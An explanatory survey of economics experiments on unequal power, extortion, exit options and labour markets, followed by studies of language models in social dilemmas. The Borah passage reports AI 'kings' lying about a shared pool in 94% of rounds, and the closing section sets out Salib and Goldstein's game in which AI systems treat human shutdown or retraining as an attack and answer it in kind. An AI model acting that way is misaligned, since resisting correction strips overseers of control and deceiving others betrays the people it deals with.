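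This does not prove that they were following Press and Dyson's strategy. Becks and Milinski counted players as potential extortioners only if they had earned at least 10% more than their partners, which was also the condition for the bonus. They also say the behaviour was not strictly extortion.

After the game, players rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners gave generous players an average of 2.0 in the game without a bonus, and gave extortioners 5.1 when only the extortioner could win the bonus. The extortioners' partners would probably have looked for someone else if they could.

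### One player chooses the partners

In their 2016 experiment, Hilbe and colleagues gave that choice only to the stronger side. In every round, a "double player" played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players", and could cooperate with one while defecting against the other. The single players did not play each other. The payoffs were the same as before. The game lasted 60 rounds, but the players knew only that there would be many.

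Seventeen groups played with fixed partners. In another 29 groups, a third single player waited without playing or earning anything. After every ten rounds, the double player could replace one of the two active single players with the idle one, and the replaced player then earned nothing for at least ten rounds. Everyone, including the idle player, saw all decisions after each round. The participants were 167 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg.

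A single player with a fixed partner can always secure 10 cents per round by defecting, but one whom the double player can replace may end up with nothing. In the condition for cooperation given at the start, the option to replace a player therefore lowers v, the income after a defection, from 10 cents to zero. Hilbe and colleagues show that in an endless game this allows equilibria in which both single players always cooperate and the double player almost always defects. Equal sharing is also an equilibrium, with or without replacement.

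| | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 17 | 29 |
| Double player's cooperation | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Single players' cooperation | 42.4% | 55.2% |
| Double player's earnings per interaction | 20.7 cents | 24.3 cents |
| Single players' earnings per interaction | 18.8 cents | 19.4 cents |
| Joint payoff per interaction | 39.5 cents | 43.7 cents |

These payoffs are per interaction per round, because double players had twice as many interactions as active single players. Even with fixed partners, double players earned slightly more than single players (p = 0.014), perhaps because they depended less on any one partner. With replacement, they earned 25% more. The joint payoff was 4.2 cents higher than in the groups without replacement, and 3.6 cents of this increase went to the double player.

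The single players' earnings per interaction did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.83), but this comparison excludes the rounds they sat out. In the replacement groups, three people shared two places, so each sat out 20 of the 60 rounds on average. With those rounds included, a single player in these groups earned about 12.9 cents per round, compared with 18.8 in the other groups. Some loss was unavoidable because the design added a person without adding any interactions.

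Cooperation rose significantly over time only with replacement. Between the first 20 rounds and the last 20, it rose from 37.1% to 53.9% among double players and from 43.5% to 64.4% among single players. Some of the single players' increase could have come from double players replacing defectors with cooperators. But individual single players' cooperation also rose, from 43.6% in their first ten active rounds to 56.9% in their last ten. Cooperation also rose in the groups with fixed partners, by 14 or 15 percentage points, but with only 17 groups this could be due to chance. Replacement may therefore have affected the level of cooperation more than its growth.

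### How double players used the option

Double players mostly replaced single players who cooperated too little. They replaced 51.3% of those who had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer, and 17.4% of those who had cooperated more often. They also compared the two single players, replacing 60.9% of those who had cooperated less than the other and 20.6% of the rest. Even when both had cooperated in more than half of the rounds, the less cooperative of the two was replaced 41.7% of the time.

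Single players therefore competed with each other. A single player who cooperated more than half the time could still be replaced if the other cooperated even more. The double player could benefit from this competition without returning all the cooperation it produced.

Of the 29 double players who could replace their partners, 13 exploited them clearly enough for Hilbe and colleagues to call these players extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who had fixed partners (p = 0.007).

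| With replacement | Extortioner's group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 13 | 16 |
| Double player's cooperation | 37.1% | 51.9% |
| Single players' cooperation | 59.2% | 51.9% |
| Double player's earnings per interaction | 27.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| Single players' earnings per interaction | 16.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| Joint payoff per interaction | 43.2 cents | 44.2 cents |

The average for single players combines two different situations. Those with an extortioner earned less than single players with fixed partners, while those with another kind of double player earned more. Replacement therefore did not always harm the active weak players. Extortion mainly redistributed money. Extortioners earned 5 cents more per interaction than other double players, and their partners earned 6 cents less than the partners of other double players, so the joint payoff was almost the same.

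Extortioners cooperated after 42.9% of their partners' cooperative moves, while their partners cooperated after 78.0% of theirs. More than half of the extortioners' income came from rounds in which they defected against a cooperator. They also cooperated less in the last five rounds of each ten-round block (30.4%) than in the first five (43.8%), while their partners showed no similar drop. Perhaps extortioners took more as the replacement decision approached because they expected their partners to be especially careful. They could then start the next block more cooperatively, with a new partner or one who had just avoided replacement.

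Extortioners were also more selective. The least cooperative single player in an extortioner's group was active for an average of 30 rounds and earned €4.59 over the whole game, compared with 35.3 rounds and €7.53 in other groups.

### What counts as an extortioner

To qualify as an extortioner, a double player had to cooperate at least 10% less than the single players. The least cooperative single player also had to earn less than the most cooperative one, so that cooperating was more profitable even for exploited players. This is much looser than Press and Dyson's formal definition, which requires a precise algebraic relationship between a player's probabilities of cooperating, as *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains.

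The two parts of the rule gave very different results. About 76% of double players gave their partners a reason to cooperate, both with replacement (22 of 29) and without it (13 of 17). But more of them cooperated clearly less than their partners with replacement (15 of 29) than without it (three of 17). A Fisher's exact test on this second difference gives a p-value of about 0.03, so there is still evidence of more exploitation with replacement when the rule doesn't require giving partners a reason to cooperate. This evidence is weaker than the published comparison suggests, partly because only one of the three exploiters with fixed partners met both conditions.

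The rule also guarantees that extortioners earn more than their partners. In this game, a player's lead in earnings is 50 cents times the difference between the partner's cooperation rate and the player's own. In the extortioners' groups, that difference was 22.1 percentage points, which gives the 11-cent lead shown in the table.

The rule does not guarantee that extortioners will earn more than other double players, because their partners could have responded by defecting. That comparison is more informative, but Hilbe and colleagues did not assign anyone to be an extortioner. A double player who by chance met very obliging partners could more easily cooperate less than those partners did, and would also have earned more. The extra 5 cents may therefore overstate what another double player would have gained by switching to extortion. With only 13 extortioners, a few unusually obliging groups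 could affect the average.

### Why resistance failed

The students in the 2014 experiment could lower the extortioner's payoff while losing a moderate amount themselves. When the strong player could replace the weak one, the weak player lost more by resisting, and the strong player could end the resistance sooner.

The averages give a rough estimate of what a single player loses by refusing to cooperate with an extortioner for a ten-round block. Defecting brings at least 10 cents per round, while extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents on average, so refusing costs at most about €0.60 during the block. It also makes the player less cooperative than the other single player, which raises the chance of replacement by about 40 percentage points. A lost block is worth €1.61, so the added risk costs about another €0.65, roughly doubling the total. This estimate does not include the possibility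 that the double player will not take the person back after ten rounds.

Refusing to cooperate also hurts a double player less than it hurt the programmed extortioner. The extortioner had only one partner, so a student who defected for 60 rounds kept its income close to 10 cents throughout. A double player still earns money from the other single player and waits at most ten rounds before being able to replace the one who refuses. The double player can therefore end the conflict without behaving better, which removes one of the main reasons to resist.

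In questionnaires, most double players said they knew they were in a stronger position, and single players said they knew they had to keep the double player satisfied. A few single players opposed an extortioner, who usually replaced them soon afterwards, and many replaced players appear to have regretted their early decisions. Single players cooperated after 43.9% of an extortioner's defections, while students in the 2014 experiment cooperated after only 22.0% of the program's defections.

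Single players might have done better by resisting together. The double player could replace only one of them every ten rounds, so if both resisted, at least one would remain. But they could not talk, and a replacement who had been earning nothing had little reason to join in. Each single player could also gain from the other's resistance by being more cooperative, unlike the friends who destroyed their money together in the power-to-take game.

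Only the groups with replacement had an extra player, a threat of earning nothing and competition for two places, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered most. Paying idle players 10 cents per round would remove much of the threat but keep the competition. Letting the double player exclude someone without replacing them would test whether the waiting player matters.

### One-sided choice in other games

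In other experiments, too, the power to choose or exclude partners raised cooperation. Coricelli, Fehr and Fellner-Röhling (2004), in *Partner Selection in Public Goods Experiments*, had people play a two-person public-goods game in six series of five rounds. After each series, players could pay to select a new partner from their group. They cooperated significantly more when selection was one-way than when it was two-way.

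Levati (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, reports a larger public-goods game in which one member, the leader, contributed before the others. Having a leader raised contributions, especially when the leader could exclude members. Whether one person stayed leader or the members took turns made no significant difference. Followers in such experiments usually contribute less than their leader, so the person with the power to exclude does not necessarily contribute the least.

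The order of moves may explain the contrast with the double players. A leader contributes first, so one who gives little sets a poor example and risks receiving little in return. A double player chooses at the same time as the single players and can defect while they cooperate. The permanent punishers in Bonn, most of whom abused their role, also chose at the same time as the rest of their group.

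## Outside options and the freedom to leave

The double players in Kiel and Hamburg could drop a partner who had nowhere else to go. If either player can end the relationship, a cooperator no longer has to put up with a cheat, but a cheat can also leave before the partner retaliates. A better outside option also raises the continuation probability that cooperation requires. Experiments can show whether the freedom to leave does more to protect cooperators or to help cheats escape.

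### Leaving a bad partner

*Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hauk and Nagel 2000, published in 2001) compared three rules among students in Barcelona, with 21 students under each. Every student played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with six others at once, then repeated this nine times with new player numbers. Each player gained 5 points if both cooperated and lost 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 7 points and the partner lost 6.

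Under the first rule, everyone had to play. Under the other two, players chose before each round which partners they wanted to play with. A pair that did not play earned nothing, which was better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. One of these rules made a pair play if at least one of them wanted to, while the other required both to agree, so either player could refuse to play.

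| | Everyone must play | Both must opt out | Either can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, share of all cases | 36% | 38% | 25% |
| Defection, share of all cases | 64% | 26% | 20% |
| No game played | – | 36% | 54% |
| Cooperation in games played | 36% | 58% | 51%* |
| Cooperation in the last five games, share of all cases | 43% | 45% | 26% |

*The shares higher up in this column imply about 55%.

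When either player could opt out, defection fell by more than two-thirds compared with compulsory play, but total cooperation also fell. The fall in defection is statistically significant (p = 0.03). The fall in cooperation is less certain (p = 0.11) because the test treats each session as one observation and there were only a few sessions.

With practice, students learned to cooperate under the first two rules, but hardly at all when either player could leave. Hauk and Nagel argue that a cooperative player sometimes needs a few rounds to win over a doubtful partner, and cannot do so if the partner has left. When a game needed only one willing player, that player could keep the other in it and go on cooperating.

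Under this rule, students who had opted out but had to play anyway defected 81% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had chosen to play. Most of the games that students avoided would therefore have gone badly, at least in that round. Students tried to leave in 68% of cases after mutual defection, 48% after a partner had cheated them, 49% after they had cheated a cooperator, and only 2% after mutual cooperation.

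Hauk and Nagel report choices, not earnings, and their averages don't show whether the freedom to leave made people richer. The averages imply that each player earned between 0.1 and 1.2 points per round when everyone had to play, and between 0.5 and 1.1 when either player could opt out, depending on how often cooperators met defectors.

### When the fallback improves

Wilson and Wu varied the payoff from leaving, which had been constant in Barcelona, using 291 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Two partners ran a joint project, and cooperating meant paying $1 for extra effort. The partners learned only whether the project had succeeded. It succeeded 98% of the time if both cooperated, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. On average, mutual cooperation paid each player $1.47 per round and mutual defection $1.15, while a lone defector earned $1.75 and the partner $0.75. The continuation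 probability was 0.8.

If the players could have seen each other's choices, cooperation would have required a continuation probability of at least 0.47 without an exit, 0.56 with a fallback of $1.25 and 0.70 with a fallback of $1.35, all below 0.8. But because players had to judge each other by uncertain results, theory rules out cooperation at $1.35 and predicts that pairs will split up at once.

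| Fallback per round | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation while still together | Rounds 2–5 spent together | Cooperation in round 5, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 49% | 42% | 100% | 36% |
| $0.75 | 63% | 58% | 97% | 51% |
| $0.85 | 63% | 55% | 98% | 49% |
| $0.95 | 83% | 74% | 94% | 63% |
| $1.05 | 63% | 58% | 75% | 37% |
| $1.15 | 51% | 53% | 79% | 37% |
| $1.25 | 60% | 59% | 76% | 37% |
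| $1.35 | 53% | 52% | 74% | 31% |

Students cooperated more from the first round when they had the option to leave, even if the fallback was too poor to be worth taking. This was already true in the first game, before anyone had met a cheat or lost a partner, so experience cannot explain it. Wilson and Wu suggest that the option made people think about later rounds. The high figures for the $0.95 fallback come from one session of 16 students, so they don't show that it is better than the next higher or lower one.

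A better fallback reduced cooperation by ending more relationships, but partners who stayed together did not cooperate less. The change came between fallbacks of $0.95 and $1.05, even though mutual defection paid $1.15 on average. A player who stayed and defected was guaranteed only $1.00, so a cautious player might prefer a guaranteed $1.05.

Students left mainly when they had cooperated and the project had failed. They did so in 27% of these cases when the fallback was above $1 and in 4% when it was below. Many were giving up on a partner who had probably cheated, since projects failed only 2% of the time when both partners cooperated. When leaving paid badly, students tended to stay and defect in return.

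Earnings fell and then rose as the fallback increased. Wilson and Wu measure efficiency on a scale where mutual defection is zero and mutual cooperation is 100%. Efficiency averaged 47% with fallbacks below $1, dropped to about 24% at $1.05 and then rose by roughly ten points for every ten cents added to the fallback. The later rise came from the larger payments to people who split up. At $1.35, efficiency was 55%, less than the 62.5% that everyone would have reached by leaving at once.

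### Leaving for fear of being left

People may also leave a partner who has done nothing wrong. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, had pairs contribute to a common project with uncertain results and varied how hard it was to leave. Pairs earned more when leaving was hard. When it was easy, too many people left, partly because they overestimated the chance that their partner would leave and did not want to be alone in the project.

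*Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships* reports a similar result from a game about ordering stock before demand is known. Pairs who had to stay together earned more on average than players who could leave and find a new partner. According to Wilson and Wu, an earlier version of this study by Hyndman and Honhon found that players ended relationships too readily after a few bad results that could have been due to chance.

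Wilson and Wu cite a 2011 experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis in which people in a network cooperated much more when they could change their connections frequently. The value of leaving a partner in that network depended on who else was available, and cooperators could find each other. In the Pittsburgh experiment, by contrast, a student who left received a fixed sum and could not replace that partner until the next game.

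### Who pays for the break-up

Wilson and Wu also tried three rules that paid the two partners different amounts after a split. The table compares them with an equal fallback of $1.25, using the last ten games of each session.

| Who gets more after the split | Higher and lower fallback | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in rounds 1–5 | Rounds 2–5 spent together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1.25 each | 57% | 42% | 70% |
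| The one who leaves | $1.25 and $0.75 | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| The one left behind | $1.35 and $1.25 | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| The more cooperative one | $1.25 and $0.75 | 89% | 83% | 94% |

Rewarding the person who left destroyed nearly all cooperation. Students left in the first round in 89% of cases. If both left together, a coin toss decided who got the higher sum, so each could expect $1.00, less than they would have earned by staying and defecting. But anyone who stayed risked getting $0.75. As in the preemptive strike game, people made a wasteful move because they expected the other person to make it first.

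Paying the person left behind ten cents more had a much smaller effect on cooperation, but it changed how people punished. After a failed attempt to cooperate, only 9% left, about a third of the usual rate with a good fallback. Almost half stayed and defected, about twice the usual rate. The extra ten cents gave each partner a reason to wait for the other to end a bad relationship.

The last rule gave the higher sum to whoever had cooperated more often, as a fair judge might in a divorce. It produced the most cooperation of any version and an efficiency of 77%. If a cheat's partner left, the cheat would get only $0.75 and the partner would get $1.25, more than the partner would get by staying and defecting. The cheat's low payoff reduces the threshold in the simple formula to 0.28. The option to leave therefore protected cooperators without giving cheats an attractive exit. However, the "judge"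 was a computer that knew every choice. Human arbitrators would have to work out who had cheated, and even the partners couldn't always tell.

### When only one partner has somewhere to go

Under all these rules, both partners started with the same rights, and their payments after a split differed only because of what they had done. Neither Hauk and Nagel nor Wilson and Wu tested the case closest to unequal power, in which one player has a permanently better fallback. Wilson and Wu considered it and noted that theory allows "abusive" equilibria, in which one player defects while the other cooperates because the defector can credibly threaten to leave.

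Suppose, using their payoffs, that the strong player gets $1.25 and the weak player $0.75 if the pair splits up, and that both can see what the other does. If the strong player defects every second round while the weak player always cooperates, the strong player earns an average of $1.61 per round and the weak player $1.11. If the weak player rebels, the strong player can leave and still earn more than from mutual defection, while the weak player gets only $0.75. The weak player therefore does better by accepting the arrangement, though $1.11 is much less than the $1.47 from equal cooperation. One-sided replacement had much the same effect on the single players in Kiel and Hamburg.

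Bargaining theory adds that an outside option may give a player no leverage if it is too poor. In the alternating-offer game that Vollstädt used, suppose the money keeps 90% of its value for both players after each rejection. The first player should then get about 53% and the second 47%. Suppose the second player can also reject an offer and take an outside sum worth 40% of the total. Nothing should change, because leaving would bring less than the 47% available by staying. If the outside sum is 60%, the first player must offer 60%, but no more. A simpler and once common prediction gives each player their outside sum and splits the rest equally, so the second player would get 70% when the outside sum is 40%, and 80% when it is 60%.

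Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested these two predictions in 1989, and the first did better, because an option mattered mainly when it was worth taking. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) varied what each bargainer received if they failed to agree. Agreements moved in favour of the person with the higher payment, but by much less than theory predicts. Inequality aversion could explain this, since it draws agreements towards an equal split.

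### Scarce jobs and scarce workers

People on one side of a market have good alternatives when the other side outnumbers them. Brown, Falk and Fehr studied a labour market with too few jobs in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (2004). Their *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2011, published in 2012) compared that market with one that had too few workers.

Each session had 17 participants and lasted 15 periods. Jobs were scarce when there were seven firms and ten workers, and workers were scarce when there were ten firms and seven workers. Each firm could hire one worker per period. It offered a wage and asked for a certain effort, either publicly or to one particular worker. A worker who accepted then chose an effort from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort earned the firm 10 points, and the worker's cost rose with effort from 0 to 18 points. Workers without a job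 got 5 points for the period, and firms without a worker got nothing.

In the main version, workers could give less effort than they had promised, but firms could recognise them and decide whether to rehire them. In a second version, everyone got a new identity each period, so nobody could build a relationship. In a third, workers had to provide the effort the contract required.

| Version | What was scarce | Wage | Effort | Firm's earnings per trade | Worker's earnings per trade | Trades in relationships of six periods or more |
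|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort voluntary, rehiring possible | Jobs | 40.1 | 6.9 | 29 | 29 | 45% |
| | Workers | 54.2 | 6.7 | 13 | 44 | 23% |
| Effort voluntary, new identities | Jobs | 24.3 | 3.3 | 9 | 21 | – |
| | Workers | 41.6 | 4.9 | 8 | 35 | – |
| Effort enforced | Jobs | 33.3 | 9.3 | 60 | 17 | 4% |
| | Workers | 72.6 | 9.6 | 23 | 56 | 2% |

In the main version, workers earned 15 points more per trade when workers were scarce than when jobs were scarce, and firms earned 16 points less, while effort and the joint payoff hardly changed. The differences are larger when people who found no partner are included. The average worker then earned about 22 points per period when jobs were scarce and 44 when workers were scarce, while the average firm's earnings fell from 29 to 9.

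Even so, scarcity affected wages much less when firms relied on voluntary effort. Wages rose by 14 points in the main version, where effort was voluntary, and by 39 when it was enforced. When jobs were scarce, firms that could enforce effort took most of the gain, while firms that depended on workers' goodwill split it equally with them. Workers' freedom to do less made up for the lack of other jobs.

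### Why effort did not fall

A worker who can easily find another job has less to fear from dismissal. Brown and colleagues found some signs of this. When workers were scarce, 53% of trades were one-off deals, compared with 38% when jobs were scarce. Firms in both markets offered a new contract to about 80% of workers who had done what was asked. When jobs were scarce, 98% of workers accepted the offer, but only 72% did when workers were scarce. Most of those who refused moved to a firm that paid at least as much. The difference in the length of relationships could still be due to chance (p = 0.15), because the length varied a good deal between the five sessions in each market.

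Even when workers were scarce, they had something to lose by cheating. Firms offered their current worker about 15 points more than they offered publicly. When jobs were scarce, the difference was 24 points. Firms also offered more to workers who had worked hard. When workers were scarce, a worker who cheated could find another job at once, but it would probably pay less. Towards the end of the experiment, when a good reputation was worth less, effort fell in both markets, and it fell earlier and further when workers were scarce.

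Brown and colleagues argue that higher wages made up for the weaker threat, because some workers repay a generous wage with more effort. The version with new identities supports this. Workers there had no reputation to protect, yet gave about 0.1 units more effort for each extra point of wage, whichever side was scarce. Wages were 17 points higher when workers were scarce, enough to account for the whole difference between effort levels of 3.3 and 4.9.

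The same figures show why generosity was less attractive to firms when workers had good alternatives. In the main version, a wage ten points higher went with about 14 more points of output when jobs were scarce and about 10 more when workers were scarce. When workers were scarce, firms therefore roughly broke even on a raise and paid it because they had to compete for workers. These are correlations, since firms chose what to offer and to whom. Brown and colleagues also ran the sessions with scarce jobs one to five years before those with scarce workers, so the two groups of students may have differed in other ways.

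## Experiments with AI agents as players, and what could carry over

In the experiments described so far, all the players were people, apart from a few computer programs. Other experiments have had people play with partners they believed to be machines, or have had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play every role in a game. The model receives the rules and the history of the game as text and replies with a move. Most of these experiments give all players the same power, so they mainly show how AI agents differ from people as partners.

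### How people treat artificial partners

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat human and AI partners in nine experiments, using four classic social dilemmas and a new game called Reciprocity. Participants expected AI agents to cooperate as much as people would. They still cooperated less with a cooperative AI agent than with a cooperative person, but only when this served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting a person but not an AI agent. These experiments predate ChatGPT, so people may treat today's systems differently.

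Exploitation of artificial agents also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used two classic games in the United States and Japan. Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, but the researchers found no such exploitation in Japan. They suggest that people in Japan feel equally guilty about mistreating a person and a well-meaning robot, according to a statement from LMU Munich (*Philosophy*).

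Psychologists call the lower cooperation with machines the "machine penalty". *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) mentions another common explanation: people exploit AI agents because they think machines respond less to social cues and sanctions. The penalty can also apply to people who let an AI decide for them. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew a language model was deciding for the other side, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

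### Rewarding and punishing supposed machines

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, tested whether sanctions reduce the machine penalty. They had 1,988 people in the United States play 20 rounds of the four-player public-goods game described at the start, with 20 tokens each per round. Some participants knew their three partners were people. The researchers falsely told others that all three were machines. Because every player was human, the way machines play could not explain any difference between the two groups.

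In some versions, players could pay 4 tokens to take 12 from a partner. In others, they could pay 4 to give a partner 12, or could choose to do either. One punishment cancelled the whole gain from keeping 20 tokens. All players had the same power to punish.

| What players could do after each round | Groups | Drop in contributions with supposed machines, in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
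| See only the group's total | 171 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 82 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward | 82 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish | 81 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish | 81 | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but only the two together closed the gap between what people contributed with supposed machines and with known humans. With supposed machines, people contributed 1.8 tokens more when they had both options than when they had only one (p = 0.025). With known humans, they contributed about one token less, though this difference could be due to chance. Part of the gap may therefore have closed because people became less generous to each other. The researchers had not predicted this result and describe their explanation of it as exploratory.

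People rarely punished, using about 2–3% of their opportunities with human partners and 4% with supposed machines. They rewarded supposed machines much less often than humans (47% against 73% when only rewards were available). The possibility of punishment seems to have mattered more than its use. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to cut their next contribution, as if testing how little they could give. This pattern disappeared when the partners could also punish.

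The gap probably overstates how much each person held back because they thought their partners were machines. Everyone in a "machine" group believed this, so everyone contributed less. People who match what others give would then have given even less, whoever they thought the others were.

### Playing against GPT-5.2

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a real AI partner, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each of the 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 0.8. The payoffs were 37 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, sustaining cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 0.35, or about 0.65 under a stricter condition that allows for doubt about the partner. The game's probability of 0.8 exceeded both thresholds,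 so people had good reason to cooperate.

| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | about 77% |

With chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 at least as much as with another person. Cooperation was about eight percentage points higher with GPT-5.2, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and was no longer clear in the last three games. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it does not show whether people in that condition would have cooperated less with GPT-5.2 than with another person.

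GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. Its play was closest to tit-for-tat, but it punished defections for longer than people did, which made it hard to exploit. Many people who could not chat still defected, although always defecting against a tit-for-tat partner earns 105 in a game of average length (37 in the first round and 17 in each later round), compared with 150 for cooperating.

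Participants also used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. When they could chat before every round, their most common strategy against GPT-5.2 was to cooperate unconditionally (40%, compared with 15% against a person), while their most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat (also 40%). These estimates are uncertain because players who cooperate in nearly every round give little sign of how they would respond to a defection. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish when the partner defected.

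### Language models playing each other

Early language models cooperated readily, but the likely length of the relationship had little effect on their behavior. Anwar and Georgalos cite Akata and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection and did not respond to changes in the continuation probability. In a 2023 experiment by Kasberger and colleagues, pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated often, whatever the continuation probability and the reward for cooperating. Both models are now old, but if newer ones behave the same way, the condition for cooperation given at the start will not predict what they do.

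Small open models can be too cooperative to stand in for people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested Falcon 7B Instruct, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Phi Mini MoE Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most of which date from before 2025. When opponents changed between rounds, several models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people.

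In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding punishment to a public-goods game did not make language models contribute more. Punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiment used for comparison, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among AI agents running on models of several sizes. The agents also showed no sign of retaliating, since receiving punishment in one round was barely correlated with punishing in the next (−0.13 to +0.12).

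In prisoner's dilemmas, however, AI agents do respond to defection. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 well-known strategies and found that they cooperated readily, responded when provoked and were generous. GPT-5.2's long punishments are another example. Answering defection with defection may be easier for language models than deciding when a separate, costly fine is worthwhile, but the difference could also come from the different models and instructions used in these studies.

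In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), AI agents playing a public-goods game chose before each round between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, avoided costly punishment and free-rode more often than other models. Every agent could choose its group, so none had more power to leave than another.

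### AI bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one AI agent more power to take than the others. The game adapts a 2011 experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30 in steps of $3. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to a limit of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. An agent that takes z dollars in a round earns

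z/3 + (what remains in the pool)/4.

An agent who takes $3 therefore earns 1, but each of the four agents, including the taker, loses 0.75. The taker's net gain is 0.25 and the group's net loss is 2. If the pool starts full, the group can take $60 per round, or $15 each, without shrinking it.

In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time. In the boss version, three workers choose first, then the boss sees what they took and can also take up to $30. In the third version, a king also moves last but can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king can also lie to the three peasants about the size of the pool before they choose.

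Borah tested 11 models, with the same model playing all four roles in each game. The table covers six of these models and shows how many of the five runs with each lasted all 12 rounds. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B date from 2024.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie | Amount the king took in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | $17.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $72.60 |
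| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $60.00 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | $12.60 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $28.80 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $25.80 |

*The round 1 amounts are averages from the version in which the king cannot lie.*

Across all 11 models, the share of runs that lasted to the end was 34.5% lower with a boss, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie, but the models differed greatly. Gemini-3.1-Flash, like GPT-4o, kept the pool from running out in every run with a king, and its king took only 15.2% of the remainder per round. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made little difference to GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, so they were not just acting out the roles those words suggest.

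Like the upstream players in the irrigation game, GPT-5's bosses took more than an equal share. They did so in every round, but the pool survived and the joint payoff was about the same as with equal power (942 against 925). With a king, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average and the four agents together earned 185. That is less than the 231 each agent averaged with equal power, so even the king earned much less.

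Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. That fits the games with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, where the kings emptied most of the pool in the first round. But in the games with GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, the peasants also took more than a sustainable share in most of their decisions. This may have been a response to the king's power. When GPT-5 played a peasant, human readers classed only 35% of its reasoning as cooperative, compared with 90% when it played a worker under a boss. As a peasant, it often reasoned that restraint was pointless if the king could take everything. Taking more did not make the king behave better, and the pool collapsed sooner.

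The kings who could lie did so in 94% of rounds. Five of the six models in the table usually understated the size of the pool, which encourages peasants to leave more for the king. However, the rules made announcing the pool's size a special power of the king, so the models may have treated lying as part of the game.

The 19 human kings in the original experiment took $18.16 on average. On the most plausible reading of the figures, about $70 was available to them, so they took roughly a quarter. Taking everything would have earned a king only about $6 more than taking nothing, so a king gave up little by holding back. The comparison with AI kings is imperfect because the people played just once, while an AI king in the first round had 11 more rounds at stake. That makes the large amounts taken by Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini harder to explain as self-interest.

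None of these games let one side punish harder than the other, or leave or replace a partner who could not do the same. The extra power that kings and bosses had was the power to take. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) comes closer with a framework that adds managers, elections and adjustable visibility of punishment to a public-goods game for language models. It notes that existing tests of AI agents do not let them compete for power within a group.

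### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply game theory directly to conflict between people and AI. Salib is a legal scholar and Goldstein a philosopher. They consider AI systems that can pursue long-term goals of their own, some of which conflict with human goals. Each side can either attack the other, meaning that it tries to disempower it permanently, or ignore it. For people, shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack. The payoffs are as follows, with the humans' first:

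| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side's best move is to attack. Repetition cannot sustain cooperation as it does in the laboratory, because a permanently defeated player cannot punish the attack in the next round.

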